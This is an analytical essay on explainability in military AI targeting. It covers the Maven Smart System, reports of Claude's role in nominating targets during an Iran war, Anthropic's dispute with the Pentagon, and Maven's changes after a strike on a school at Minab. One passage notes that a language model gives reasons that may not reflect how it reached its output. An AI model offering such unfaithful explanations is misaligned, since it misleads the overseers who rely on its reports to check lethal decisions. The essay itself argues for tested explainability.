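While policy called for systems that people could understand, the Pentagon was adding some of the hardest models to understand. The Maven Smart System was in use before chatbots were used in targeting. Just Security, citing Manson's book, says Maven was used in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. By the Iran war, it reportedly included language models.

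Accounts differ on what these models did. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) describes Claude as one part of a larger platform, correcting a looser account of a "Claude-based system" behind many core decisions. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) also calls a published description of Claude's role inaccurate. The roughly 1,000 targets may well have come from the platform as a whole rather than from Claude alone. Maven's parts are opaque in different ways, so an overseer who wants an explanation first has to know which part produced the target nomination.

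A language model will give reasons when asked, whether or not they reflect how it reached its output, so its supplier can satisfy a loosely written requirement for explanations without building anything. This is a strong reason to define "explainable" with a test.

Speed and scale are easier to sell than explanations. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, described the Iran war as the first large operation that AI had made "substantially more productive", according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Sankar has a commercial interest, but Steven Feldstein, a former official speaking as a critic, described similar priorities. He told O'Connor that militaries deploy targeting systems mainly for efficiency, to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. President Trump's order in June to speed up military AI, which Weaver reported, added to the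 pressure.

In his essay for the Lieber Institute, Sullivan suggests two reasons why governments have moved away from explainability. The success of ChatGPT and similar systems encouraged them to develop first and deal with explanations later. Many people also believe that better models are necessarily harder to explain. That belief is often wrong for models that use tabular data, but easier to defend for language models.

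Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 shows that a supplier can also try to impose limits. The company wanted its contract to prohibit using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and did not think a private company should decide which military operations were acceptable. It rejected the safeguards, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI, according to Just Security.

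Anthropic's objection on weapons was about reliability, so it resembles Wood's position more than a demand for explanation. It did not rule out software that recommends targets to people, so a model too unreliable to fire a weapon by itself could still influence which buildings they attack. Claude was reportedly part of Maven during the war with Iran.

One supplier's refusal may achieve little when others can take its place. After the refusal, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to use their services on classified networks. All eight agreed to "lawful operational use", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. That phrase makes the law the outer limit. Any existing legal duty for commanders to understand a nomination still applies, but the phrase gives suppliers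 no separate duty to help them.

### What changed after the strike on Minab

The best-documented changes to a targeting system in service followed the strike on the school. Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to a September Bloomberg report that The Yeshiva World summarises. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

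Military experts told Semafor that human reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if they noticed something odd, would have asked for computer-vision software to compare satellite images for changes. It was unclear whether anyone had made such a request at Minab. The new version of Maven can reportedly look for inconsistencies without a person first becoming suspicious.

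These changes mostly concern data provenance and verification. None of the reported changes replaces an opaque model with a readable one or explains why Maven ranks one building above another. This fits the investigators' reported finding that the main fault was an old label nobody had corrected. The pressure for change came from a disaster and the reviews that followed, not from a rule on explainability. An account of how the military's process had failed seems to have been enough for engineers to know what to fix.

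The new checks may also be opaque, and they will make mistakes. Suppose that 130 of 13,000 planned targets have a false label, and that the software flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 104 false labels and about 644 correct ones, so only 14% of its 748 warnings would be right. Analysts would need about 250 hours to check them all at 20 minutes each. Officers who learn that most warnings are false may dismiss them, as senior officials reportedly dismissed the alerts about old intelligence before Minab. A short reason with each warning, such as "a current map shows a school here", would let analysts settle many of them in seconds.

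Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst heeds a warning and removes a school from a target list, the false label stays in the database until the people who maintain the database change it, and another program could use it in the meantime.

The Pentagon has not published any test of the new version. It could check whether the software flags the school on February's target list, but the engineers knew about that case when they made the changes. A better test would mix correct entries with other outdated ones that the engineers had never seen, and count how many false labels the officers using the software removed.
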